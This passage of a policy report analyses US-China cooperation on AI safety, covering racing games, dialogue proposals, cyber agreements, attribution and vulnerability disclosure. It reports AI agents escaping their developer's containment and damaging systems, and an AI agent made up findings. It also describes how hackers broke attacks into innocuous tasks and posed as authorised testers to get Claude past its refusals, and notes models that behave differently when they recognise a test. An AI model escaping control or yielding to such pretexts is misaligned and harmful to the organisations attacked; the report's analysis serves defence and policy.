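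They drew similar tables, starting from a prisoner's dilemma and lowering the value of racing, which they argued was riskier and less rewarding than its supporters think. In their revised version, a country gets 3 if both sides hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They concluded that racing was no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But on those numbers racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case depends on their further claims that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that checks and penalties can change the payoffs.

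A country that skips containment tests is likely to be among the first victims of its own agents, which lowers the reward for rushing. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, for example, they damaged OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face. On containment, then, the governments are probably in the game with the 3. Many officials see a promise not to build more capable models as closer to the game with the 5, since a country that kept such a promise alone could fall far behind. A form of cooperation that works for containment may therefore fail for limits on capability.

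The model leaves out a lot. Its numbers are invented, so the threshold of two thirds has no meaning outside the example. It gives both countries the same payoffs, although one is ahead. Governments also don't build the agents themselves, and the US government didn't decide that OpenAI's agents should escape.

The game's biggest omission is repeated play. Real governments meet again and can retaliate. In the version with the 5, a government that breaks a joint restraint gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round if its rival rushes from then on. Restraint can therefore be the better choice if, after each round, the chance of another is greater than one in three. This holds only if the rival notices the breach and the first breach doesn't give the government that commits it a decisive lead.

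### Acting in parallel and exchanging technical practice

The least ambitious proposal is what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would make its AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would talk so that both get better at it. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan gave two examples that matter for agents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Experts could compare ways of building a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that reliably contains a model, and ways of testing a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test.

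Sheehan offers a rough guide to what is safe to share. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. He also thinks Americans could learn from China, which already has a working system for registering and testing models, though he wouldn't copy its controls on speech.

This approach doesn't require either side to believe the other's promises. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a danger very seriously, the Americans can't simply accept it, but the answers to detailed questions will often show whether anyone there has thought hard about the problem. In the game with the 3, good answers might move a government's estimate past the threshold, though poor ones could move it the wrong way. In the game with the 5, the answers would change nothing. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient and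 treats binding agreements as a bonus.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) borrows the word "parallel" and says more about how the talks should run. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and would contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Neither side would offer a concession or ask for one. The agenda would start with hacking, weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure, and would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models. The experts could discuss how to secure open-weight models, but the Americans wouldn't press China to stop releasing them.

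Their precedent is the 2024 statement in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each had its own reasons for the policy, and neither made its commitment conditional on the other's.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that this precedent won't extend further, because there is probably no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. If he is right, exchanging practices will produce agreement only where neither government has to give up much. That still covers a good deal of the work on runaway agents, because a laboratory that learns to build a better sandbox has good reason to use it.

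Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed shared, non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, with common definitions of high-risk uses. He did so in an interview published before the Beijing summit, Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* In October he suggested beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including ones already in the news, and sharing more over time.

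### A crisis mechanism with red lines

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, has proposed a firmer form of cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that the two governments could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines, meaning specific acts or capabilities that they agree must not occur. His proposal covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by non-state actors.

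Red lines would make a warning channel more useful. An official who receives a call at night has to decide whether to wake a minister, and that is easier if the two governments have already agreed what counts as serious. The idea has some support in Beijing, where a commentary from Tsinghua CISS recommends that the two countries define red lines for national security and recognise each other's.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is too much for the next phase, and that red lines should wait until smaller steps have restored a minimum of trust. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that a mechanism can be set up and then go unused. When the US Defense Secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

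Triolo's list also needs trimming. American companies own most of the models worth stealing, so a red line against stealing models would mostly protect one side. Chan doubts that either government will accept binding limits on military AI at this stage. The list, as quoted, also omits agents that escape their developers, the danger the two governments have the best reasons to prevent together. A shorter list could start with escaped agents and criminal attacks on hospitals or power grids, and leave military uses for other talks.

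What the governments announced in September falls between the last two proposals, since it includes a warning channel but no red lines.

### Agreed limits on AI development

McGuire believes the world will eventually need agreed constraints on dangerous AI, but he considers an effective agreement unattainable for now and says Trump's aim in Beijing should be to create the conditions for one later. MacCarthy and Schonander are therefore unfair to criticise him for making such constraints a goal of the present dialogue.

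In his view, China cares more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with AI models. He thinks that as long as China believes it can catch up, it won't accept limits that might stop it, and won't keep to them if it signs an agreement. He sees three ways to change this. The United States could let China catch up and hope for good behaviour. It could wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which was followed within nine months by the first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Or it could tighten export controls until its lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, so that China would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some itself. He favours the third, alongside talks limited to safety.

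McGuire wants to make rushing less attractive to China, and he may be right that fear would do that. But his plan also changes the payoffs for the United States. A country two years ahead gains more by continuing to rush than a country eight months ahead, and it needs an agreement less. McGuire expects Washington to accept modest constraints when its advantage is greatest, but he does not explain why it would.

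Others doubt that China would respond as he expects. In a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, Triolo wrote that an Anthropic policy paper, which also favoured a larger American lead, didn't explain how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from "sharper competitive denial". Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues instead that chip controls have failed and that the two countries should negotiate a safety agreement now, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. Bessent is closer to McGuire on one point. He told CNBC in May that the talks would be different if China were the one far ahead.

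The most ambitious proposal is a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, here meaning AI far more capable than any human. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The argument for the treaty is that superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, which would make a lead in building it worthless. Because the parties would not trust each other, much of the draft covers how to verify compliance.

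If the premise is right, the smaller proposals are far too weak for the danger. But both governments would have to accept the premise before agreeing to the treaty, and Trump has said that he won't allow regulation designed to suppress AI. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He suggested standards and guidelines instead. The treaty would also not solve some of today's problems, such as criminals hijacking an agent that books trains.

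Some AI companies have themselves asked for limits. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Anthropic said after the incidents of July 2026 that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote about coordinating to slow down. Anthropic referred to "the industry" without making clear whether DeepSeek and Alibaba would take part. If they did not, the American companies would be restraining themselves alone, the worst result in either game. The paper that Triolo criticised makes it harder for Anthropic to persuade Beijing. It came out during the May summit and warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls.

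### The sceptics in Washington

Most American sceptics object to signing agreements with China but are more open to talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes a hotline, voluntary norms and regular discussion. It warns, citing two historical examples, that talks can gradually lead to binding limits that only the honest side keeps.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan pulled out in 1934 and began building freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The R Street Institute argues that AI is a harder case than either, because nothing in AI can be counted as easily as a ship's tonnage, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the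 same as one that breaks it.

The two examples offer different lessons, however. Japan announced its withdrawal, so better inspections would not have helped. The other navies needed a plan in case a member left. The biological convention had no inspections at all, so it is a warning against relying on promises alone. Both examples are strong evidence against an agreement on how capable a model may be. They are much weaker evidence against an agreement to report an escaped agent, because a government that keeps such a promise doesn't weaken itself much if the other breaks it.

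In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) judges China by how well it has kept its earlier promises. The record he described in September was poor. Chinese purchases of American soybeans, promised in May, had only recently picked up, and a sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart. He advised officials to doubt that any guardrail they couldn't enforce or verify would change Chinese behaviour. Trade promises are an imperfect guide to promises about AI, since buying soybeans costs China money while containing its own agents protects it, but they show that a summit announcement is worth little by itself.

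Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be very wary even of a channel for discussing AI, because he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought it would probably lead to intellectual property theft. Sharing detailed test methods does carry that risk, but reporting that an agent has escaped carries little of it.

### The view from Chinese universities

Chinese scholars who write about the talks mostly favour them, but worry that Washington will use safety to hold China back. In June, Tsinghua CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays on the coming dialogue. In the opening piece, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that as AI systems act more independently, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate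 attack. She wants better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability.

Sun Chenghao, also at the centre, suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He would have them start with risks that cross borders and agree on how to classify and assess them. Qi Haotian, writing about military AI, is more pessimistic and warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He thinks their situation is worse than the usual case of two powers arming out of fear, because each also hopes to use the technology to change things in its own favour. His account fits the game with the 5.

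Their colleagues' proposals are close to those of MacCarthy and Schonander, and of Chan. Another commentary from Tsinghua CISS calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. A scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China wants the two countries to exchange information on incident reports and testing methods, but only for high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She adds that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States wrote alone.

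Bessent's remarks in May give some grounds for that suspicion. He insisted that the United States must keep its lead, and said it would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at its centre for AI governance, examines these remarks and interprets them as an attempt to turn a bilateral dialogue into American rules for everyone. The paper still recommends limited cooperation, starting with the safety of powerful models and the threat from criminals and terrorists. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster was blunter, warning that safety talks could be another way to contain China.

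These essays are a better guide to what Beijing would tolerate than to what it will do. Their authors work in a system where public criticism of national policy is risky, and the essays reflect that. Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but asks for no comparable change in Beijing. Sun writes that the Geneva meeting of 2024 made AI a standing item in government talks, though no second meeting followed. The Fudan writers are franker and say that the mechanism came to a standstill. American sceptics can fairly ask what China would give up. But on escaped agents and criminal misuse, Chinese scholars and most of the American sceptics want similar things.

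### Why the wrong people met in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in technical detail, while the Chinese diplomats wanted the United States to lift its export controls. McGuire gives the same account. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the Biden-era talks modest.

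Asia Society disagrees about the American team, arguing that both governments sent generalists from diplomatic and security offices who had neither the technical capacity to judge frontier models nor any authority over them. Both accounts could be partly right if the Americans brought experts who had no power to commit anyone. McGuire served in the administration that picked the American team, which gives him a reason to blame the Chinese one.

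Sending the right people wouldn't necessarily have saved the Geneva meeting. China may have sent diplomats because it wanted to talk about export controls, and engineers with the same instructions would have raised the same complaint. Mark Beall, who argues in Townhall for talks on shared threats, thinks Geneva failed because the Americans had no leverage. Matching delegations can help only once both governments want to discuss the same subject. Bessent's list of dangers and Xi's warnings about human control suggest that the two governments are closer to wanting this than in 2024.

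### Who should lead in 2026

The trade officials now in charge have a different weakness. According to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an expiring trade truce topped the agenda when Bessent and He Lifeng met in September. R Street Institute says that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI, and fears that finance officials will make commitments to have something to announce at summits. But Bessent has the president's confidence, whereas the American negotiators in Geneva could not have passed such backing on to a new administration. Asia Society says his difficulty is that his small staff must coordinate many agencies that know more about AI.

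Neither government has a single body that both understands frontier models and has authority over them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", and its survey shows that the work is spread across many agencies.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the 2026 talks | Treasury, with the Trade Representative | Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| Testing models | CAISI; the nuclear security agency for nuclear risks | Research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT |
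| Cybersecurity | National Cyber Director, National Security Agency and others | Cyberspace Administration, police and state security ministries |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |

CAISI is the obvious technical partner, but its position is weak. It can't block a model's release, and its arrangements with AI companies are voluntary. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

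China has no equivalent office. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and laboratories that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad, but it lacks the rank and the technical staff to direct the agencies that regulate AI at home.

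Before the talks began, there were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this would make the meeting political. But Cai also has a senior role on the party commission that oversees China's internet regulator, so he could probably get an answer from the regulator faster than a trade official could. The talks need both political rank and technical knowledge, but different people can provide them.

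The simplest arrangement would keep Bessent and He as the political leads and have each name one technical office to work between summits. CAISI could take that role for the United States, and Beijing could give a testing laboratory a formal mandate. Beall similarly suggests that each side designate a counterpart with the power to build the rest of the arrangement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from the two countries' long-running military talks on safety at sea that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November did not identify who would staff even the warning channel.

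### What unofficial talks have produced

The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is the longest test of what experts can do without their governments. It held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, continuing through a pandemic, the balloon incident and two changes of American president. According to Xiao and colleagues, each side published reports on its research, and three more reports covered AI terminology.

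The work on terms is useful because officials who want to define a "serious incident" will need English and Chinese words that mean the same thing. The dialogue has also given both countries a group of people who know how the other side argues. Chan and Qi have both written for it and now take part in the public debate about the official talks.

Other unofficial meetings have dealt more directly with runaway AI. Prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed statements on red lines with Western colleagues through a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In April 2026, three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control. They wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks.

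None of these meetings could commit a government to anything, and the experts' work doesn't automatically reach officials. Asia Society reported in June that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international conferences they both attended. Chan, who knows the unofficial talks well, said in October that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject. Chinese experts can then be more confident that they are allowed to discuss it. The governments could make better use of the unofficial talks by giving participants specific tasks, such as drafting a bilingual definition of an incident, and by sending officials to hear the results.

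## Handling the lack of cooperation on cybersecurity

AI agents matter more in cybersecurity than in any other field the two governments might discuss. A terrorist who uses an agent to break into a hospital's network may need only an internet connection, while one who uses it to plan a pathogen still needs a laboratory. The runaway agents of July 2026 also did their damage by hacking.

Cybersecurity is the field in which the United States and China cooperate least. Each runs large hacking operations against the other, and each has reasons to keep its defences secret, since explaining how it detected one intruder would help the next avoid detection. The two governments made one serious attempt at restraint, in 2015, but it did not last.

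### The agreement of 2015

For years American officials had complained that Chinese military hackers were stealing designs and business plans from American companies to help Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, press leaks suggested that the White House was considering sanctions on people and companies that profited from the thefts. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the threat seemed to have worked.

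During the visit, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also promised to respond to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, and to cooperate, as far as their laws allowed, with investigations of attacks from their own territory. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reprints these terms from the White House fact sheet. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* also lists a high-level dialogue and joint work on norms for how states behave online.

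The promise did not cover spying for national security. Earlier that year, the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of about 22 million people from a federal agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, attributed the theft to China and said he "kind of" saluted the Chinese for it. An American agency would have done the same if it could, and neither president wanted to promise to give up this kind of spying.

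In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, when the American charges were new and Xi was reorganising the army. The steepest drop came in the summer before the agreement. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the apparent decline may have come from hackers hiding better. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported new attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. The agreement and the threat of sanctions probably both helped, but their effects can't be separated from those of Xi's reforms using these numbers.

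Other countries took up the idea anyway. Britain reached a similar understanding with China in October 2015, and the G20 endorsed the principle that November. The Carnegie Endowment regards the 2015 US-China summit as the foundation of an international norm against commercial hacking.

The agreement broke down gradually. The two governments held their dialogue three times under Obama, and the Trump administration replaced it with another that was held once, in October 2017. Meanwhile, the hacking had moved from the army to China's Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA) said that China was breaking the agreement. The Justice Department then charged two men with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries on the ministry's behalf, which China denied. By this time the two countries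 were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping the agreement and less reason to fear sanctions for breaking it.

The promise's wording made violations hard to prove, because it prohibited hacking for only one motive, and the motive is rarely clear from the intrusion itself. A stolen aircraft design may go to an air force or to a company that builds airliners, and the victim's logs would look the same in either case.

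### What each government accuses the other of

The most serious American charge is that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, entered the networks of power, water, transport and communications companies. American agencies and several allies said in February 2024 that some of these break-ins had happened at least five years earlier. Because the networks held little worth spying on, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. A second group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies and collected call records and, in some cases, the calls of political figures. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries.

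In a more recent American case, the Justice Department in August 2026 seized the domains behind a scanning platform and a relay for disguising traffic, both built by a group working for a private contractor in Nanjing. The contractor's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, according to *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026). Targets included NASA and the Senate, and in June the group scanned an American election system but did not get in.

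China accuses the NSA of much the same. In 2022 it said the agency had hacked a university in Xi'an that does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games. Six months later the Ministry of State Security accused the agency of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time, on which banks and power grids rely. In 2026 the accusations extended to AI products. China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

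Each government denies the other's charges. Chinese agencies have called Volt Typhoon an American invention, but the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials took a Chinese official's remarks at a private 2024 meeting as an indirect admission. The American charges generally come with more evidence that outsiders can check. The Chinese charges are still believable in outline, because documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker.

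President Trump doesn't treat ordinary spying as a scandal. He played down Chinese espionage when asked about it shortly before Xi's visit in September, and said that the United States does the same, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Denies Supplying Iran with Intel Before US Base Strike* (2026).

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets were large technology companies, banks and other financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that the group broke into a handful of them.

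People chose the targets. The group's software then divided each attack into small jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and this was enough to get past its training to refuse such work.

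Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. The tools were mostly free programs that security testers use every day, so the group's advantage came from coordinating them.

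The agents often made things up. They reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

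China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved. Some security researchers were sceptical, including Martin Zugec of Bitdefender, who told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the real rate was several per second.

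The complaint about evidence was fair, because Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders or explain why it blamed the Chinese state. The 80% to 90% share is also hard to interpret, since it depends on how one counts a unit of work. But the doubts about whether agents could do this at all look weaker now, because other attackers have since done similar things and another security company has described one of the attacks.

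### Agents in the attacks of 2026

In early July 2026, someone used up to eight agents against Taiwan's government for four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Lee takes these figures from Dream, an Israeli security company. The attacker had labelled the operation an authorised test, which is similar to what Claude was told the year before. Dream could not determine which model the attacker had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit.

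The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after giving routine work to DeepSeek and other open models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) adds that the researchers couldn't always identify the model. In a separate case reported in July, a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on organisations in Asia, according to Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026).

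People outside China also misuse American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software recognised it. It also describes criminals who stole data to extort money, and a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties.

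The case most relevant to the talks involved a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. Their agents collected foreign military documents on a schedule and examined government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Anthropic called it an espionage operation but doesn't say that anyone in government gave them orders, and one of the students was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company. When members took over an intrusion from the agents, the victims were always in China. American officials could present the case as Chinese espionage, while the Chinese police could reasonably treat it as a domestic crime.

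These cases don't show which country's models attackers use most. Claude appears often in the public record partly because Anthropic can see what its customers do and publishes some of what it finds. Makers of open-weight models can't see what their users do, and Lee says that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their products at all.

### Bessent and the French refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers got into the refrigeration controls of hundreds of French supermarkets, ran the defrost cycle continuously and set the temperature to 50°C. The food spoiled, costing several million euros. A month later France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Investigators had found text in Farsi, internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, and a pattern typical of a known Iranian unit, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). Iran's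 foreign minister rejected the charge.

Three days after France's announcement, Bessent said at the Heritage Foundation that the hackers had used "a Chinese model", and that such models are dangerous because they lack guardrails. He offered no technical evidence in public, as Yin (2026) pointed out in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, he again spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne, this time to argue that American laboratories must keep their lead. A week later Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese government newspaper, called the claim about the refrigerators baseless slander.

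The best public evidence doesn't support Bessent's claim. The security company Recorded Future, which has followed an Iranian group for about nine months, found signs that the group had installed a tool for switching between AI models. The group's servers had probably also communicated with servers hosting Claude, an American model. But Recorded Future has not established that AI played any part in the refrigeration attacks, according to *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026). Bessent may have seen intelligence that he can't publish, but Beijing would have no way to know that.

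His broader claim about guardrails is easier to defend. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek's models as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". A model's guardrails are separate from its hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a British and American government test in July gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes an exercise in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

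Moonshot has since tried to limit some of this ability. It removed hacking material from the training of its next open model, which scored 81.0% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. The new model still beat its predecessor, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A Chinese company therefore accepted a small loss of performance for safety, and American officials could have welcomed that in the talks. Bessent's accusation, made without evidence a few weeks later, gave Beijing a reason to treat the whole subject as propaganda.

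### Telling an accident from a crime or an attack

Attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an attack, has always been slow, and agents remove some of the clues investigators relied on. An elaborate operation used to suggest a government, because only governments could pay for so many skilled people. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, and a study of 832 accounts the company had banned found that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest.

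| Clue | Runaway agent | Criminal's agent | State's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High | High, even if the criminal has little | High |
| Account running the model | The developer's own | Often a customer's, used with a stolen key | A false identity or a stolen key |
| Where the traffic comes from | The developer's machines, or others the agent has entered | Rented or hijacked machines in any country | The same |
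| What it looks for first | Passwords and ways into other systems | The same | The same |
| What may give it away later | The developer finds it in its records | A demand for money, or data for sale | Often nothing |

The evidence needed to tell the cases apart tends to arrive late. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed four days to recognise them as its own. A government that suspected an attack on its power grid might not wait that long to respond.

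Suppose a power company in Chengdu finds an intruder, and officials in Beijing think there is an 80% chance that it is an American spy's agent and a 20% chance that it is a runaway agent. If both would leave the same traces, examining the traces doesn't change those odds. Then an American official calls to say that it is a runaway. Assume that a government with a real runaway would make this call 90% of the time, and that a government caught spying would use the excuse 30% of the time. Out of 100 such intrusions, Beijing would receive 18 honest calls and 24 dishonest ones. The call raises the chance of a runaway from 20% to 43%, but Beijing should still think that the caller is probably lying.

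The result changes if the caller also gives Beijing the means to stop the agent, such as a list of the machines it is using. A spy agency would rarely do this, because it would end the operation. If it did so once in 20 cases, there would be 4 dishonest calls and 18 honest ones, and the chance that the incident was an accident would rise to 82%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a warning is more credible when it includes information that a spy agency would rarely give up. Hass and Chan include clarifying attribution among the uses of an AI hotline, and it could do this only if callers had such information to share.

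Uncertainty about who did what also weakens promises. In the repeated game with the payoff of 5, a country that broke its promise gained 1 immediately and lost 2 in every later round. If its rival correctly identifies only one breach in four, the expected loss falls to 0.5 a round. Restraint is then the better choice only if the chance of another round is above two in three, up from one in three.

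Wrongly blaming a government for an attack does as much harm as missing its role in one. If criminals in China attack a hospital in Ohio and Washington blames Beijing, Washington may retaliate and end an agreement that both governments had kept. It would help to judge a government partly by what it does after learning of an attack from its territory. The 2015 agreement took this approach in its terms on requests for help. Washington could see whether the Chinese police had shut down a server even if US officials didn't know who had rented it.

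### Who learns of a software flaw first

Attackers value flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about, because no fix exists yet. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also generally bar people who find flaws from publishing them before a fix is available, or from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

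The rule has a defensive purpose, since a ministry that knows about a flaw can warn power companies and banks. But researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry's system shared reports with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security. Hackers working for the Ministry of State Security could therefore learn of a flaw before most of the world can repair it. Microsoft has suggested that the rule helps explain why Chinese state groups use so many previously unknown flaws, though no public evidence links a particular attack to a particular report.

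Chinese companies take the government's wishes seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in programs worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it, as good practice requires. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the government.

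The United States has no such rule for companies, but its agencies also keep some of the flaws they find to themselves. Officials decide case by case whether to tell the software's maker or save the flaw for spying. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until someone stole the attack code and published it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which Washington later blamed on North Korea, used that code to spread through British hospitals and Chinese universities and petrol stations.

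Agents make this dispute more urgent because they find flaws quickly. One of the Changsha group's automated projects found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Claude Mythos, the model that alarmed Beijing, is a far stronger tool than anything that group used. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

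By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and an American export order later restricted the model further. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might use the best American models to defend themselves, but they would leave the subject off the agenda because, as Triolo puts it, giving China access is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

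Each side's policy gives the other a reason for its own. A Chinese company that used Mythos to find a flaw in its product would have to tell the ministry within two days, probably before it had a fix, and it could also use the model to attack others. From Beijing's perspective, Glasswing gives American companies an early look at weaknesses in programs that Chinese hospitals also run. Those hospitals benefit when a fix is published, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger than before.

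### Leaving state espionage out

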